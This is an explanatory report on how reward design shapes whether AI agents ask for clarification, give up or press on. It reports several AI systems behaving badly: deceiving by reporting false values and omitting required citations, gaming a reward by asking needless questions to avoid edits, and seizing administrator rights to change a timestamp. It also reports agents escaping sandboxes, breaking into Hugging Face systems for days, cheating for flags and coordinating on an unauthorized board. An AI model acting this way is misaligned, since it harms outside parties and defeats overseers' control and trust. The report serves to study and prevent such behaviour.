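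OpenAI also used a monitor that checks the model's reasoning for signs of deception on a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of GPT-5. On an internal set of conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. The 81% figure may not hold in real use, where deception is rare. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of honest responses, these errors would make up nearly half of GPT-5's flags. The flagged cases ranged from minor to serious. In one category, GPT-5 did worse than o3 because it more often deliberately omitted citations that its instructions required.

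*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, by the outside evaluator Apollo Research, reports another exception. In one test, Apollo gave the model a goal and recorded whether it reported a false value. GPT-5 did so in 3% of runs, or 21% when the instructions pressed the goal strongly. The rates for o3 were 0% and 1%, although o3 was more deceptive on average across Apollo's tests. A "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, which OpenAI custom-trains to measure what a model can do, reported a false value in 93% of runs even without the extra pressure. The released model's honesty in this test must therefore depend heavily on training that the helpful-only version lacked or lost.

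### An agent that asked to avoid risk

Cursor has seen a reward push its agent, Composer, toward asking too many questions. The company also trains Composer on feedback from users, and part of the reward depends on the edits the agent makes. In March 2026, Cursor reported that Composer had at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with an edit would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the behavior through monitoring and changed the reward.

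The date-parser agent loses nothing by trying, but Composer could lose reward by making a bad edit and would lose none by asking. If the penalty for a bad edit equaled the reward for a good one, for example, asking would score higher on average whenever the edit had less than an even chance of being good. An agent that followed this rule exactly would still make the edits it was fairly sure of. But training can lead an agent to ask more often than the rule calls for, if it learns that questions are safe in general and not only when an edit is risky.

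This is a developer's account of one agent, with no comparison run under a different reward. But the agent was a production system, the developer knew the details of the reward, and the behavior changed in the direction expected from the arithmetic. The account also shows that an agent that asks more questions isn't necessarily better trained. Cursor wanted Composer to clarify ambiguous requests, but the agent was using questions to avoid work.

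In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours it tests for, having found it in GPT-5.1 Thinking. The retail agent that Bao and colleagues trained had the opposite problem, since it went ahead without a confirmation it needed. Simply rewarding confirmations might fix that problem but make unnecessary requests more common.

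### How often Claude Code stops to ask

The best public data on how often agents ask for clarification in everyday use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and the difference grew as tasks became more complex. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

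Anthropic's results don't necessarily conflict with *HiL-Dynamics*, where Claude Code seldom used its question tool and passed 3% of tasks with default settings. The two measure different things, and their models and dates differ. Trinh and colleagues knew how many gaps each task had, so they could count the questions the agent failed to ask. Anthropic counted questions and interruptions, but nobody knows how many of those sessions needed a question. If complex tasks had five times as many gaps as simple ones, an agent could ask twice as often on them and still miss most of the gaps.

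Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for stopping, on both sides.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical background | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude had stalled, was slow or was doing too much | 17% |
| To clear up a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They could carry on with the help they already had | 7% |
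| To ask for credentials or access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get permission before acting | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were to clarify an incomplete request, the behaviour closest to asking about the date format. Another 12% were requests for credentials or access, which are escalations in the sense used here. These requests are direct evidence that a released agent sometimes hands an obstacle to a person instead of trying to get around it.

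Nearly a third of interruptions supplied context or corrections, and some of those users were probably stopping an agent that had guessed instead of asking. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, so if the same third applied to both groups, users supplied context or corrections in roughly 2–3% of turns. This is a poor estimate of how often Claude guesses wrongly, because some users will have thought of the missing context only as they watched, and others won't have noticed a bad guess until the turn was over. Interruptions also depend on how people supervise the agent. Experienced users let Claude act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, so they had more reason to interrupt partway through a turn.

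In most turns a wrong guess probably wasted little time, because the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and the user could soon correct it. But by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes, nearly twice as long as three months earlier. A question near the start of one of these turns could save much more time, which gives agents some reason to ask more on complex tasks.

Anthropic qualifies its figures, noting that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that a feature called Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. Users also choose the tasks, and someone who has learned that the agent handles vague requests badly will write more detailed ones, so the agent will have less to ask about.

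The figures rule out a strong version of the third claim, that training has left released agents unable or unwilling to ask. They don't show that outcome-only rewards are harmless, because Anthropic also trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks. It recommends that other developers do the same but doesn't describe its method. If rewards based only on tests encourage guessing, this extra training would work against that incentive, and the usage data show only the combined result.

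### Models that stopped giving up

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, summer 2026) compares earlier models with an internal one designed to work alone for very long periods. The earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their sandbox, but the new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

In one test, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model. OpenAI instructed it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them to a public GitHub repository. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. When the sandbox blocked access to GitHub, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its results. It could have treated either the conflicting instructions or the blocked connection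 as a reason to ask. Earlier models abandoned the GitHub submission when the connection was blocked.

OpenAI paused access to the model, added safeguards and trained it to remember its instructions better over long runs, which kept it within bounds for longer. This suggests a cause unrelated to reward, because an agent that has lost track of the instruction "only to Slack" after many hours would not notice a conflict to ask about.

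In the more serious case, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environments during internal tests of hacking ability and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorized message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

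Some agents continued even though further work couldn't improve their score. Most had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They had read about ExploitGym online and believed that the grader also checked whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, but the agents went on attacking Hugging Face to pass it, in many cases for days. Anyone predicting their behavior from the true scoring rule would have expected them to stop, so what an agent believes about its reward can matter more than the reward itself.

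### How OpenAI explains the persistence

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. The company tries to repair faulty training tasks, but at such a large scale some still can't be solved as intended. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site so that the post's "updated" time matched a given value, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to gain full control of the machine and changed the time, which earned it a positive reward.

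An agent that stopped and wrote "the interface doesn't let me set the time" would have been right, but it would have scored 0 if the reward depended only on the time shown. The social media task is a real case like the locked folder that opens after further attempts, and OpenAI writes that such rewards can reinforce the behaviour. This sort of out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model behind most of the attack.

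This is the most direct statement by a major developer that rewarding results taught a model to push past obstacles. However, it describes a trend within one run, which OpenAI pieced together after the incident using monitors it had improved with hindsight. No second run used a reward that gave credit for stopping. Redwood Research (2026) published an independent investigation by its chief scientist and two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents from training, so it neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's explanation.

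OpenAI also wanted persistence. CyberScoop quotes the company describing the internal model as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". Some of this persistence may therefore be the intended result of training for long tasks, which OpenAI considers necessary for solving complex problems, rather than a side effect of scoring by results. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models since before GPT-5, yet the company says its previous models stopped when a sandbox blocked them. Either the rewards changed, or longer tasks and greater ability gave the new models more chances to be rewarded for persistence.

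OpenAI gave some agents far more room for reasoning than its public products allow, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. In preliminary experiments after the incident, using the harness and instructions from OpenAI's products in the same kind of test reduced the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Those instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds. The experiments did not measure how often agents gave up, so an agent in the product harness might persist just as long by permitted means.

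OpenAI is now extending its use of graders that judge how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The approach resembles the one OpenAI used for GPT-5 a year earlier, and it shares the difficulty of any reward for stopping, which is determining when stopping was right. OpenAI could remove an image from a request and be certain that the question had no answer, but it can't be certain whether the 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks are impossible. Some may be, while others may need only a better model or another day of work, and rewarding agents for abandoning those will teach them to give up too soon.
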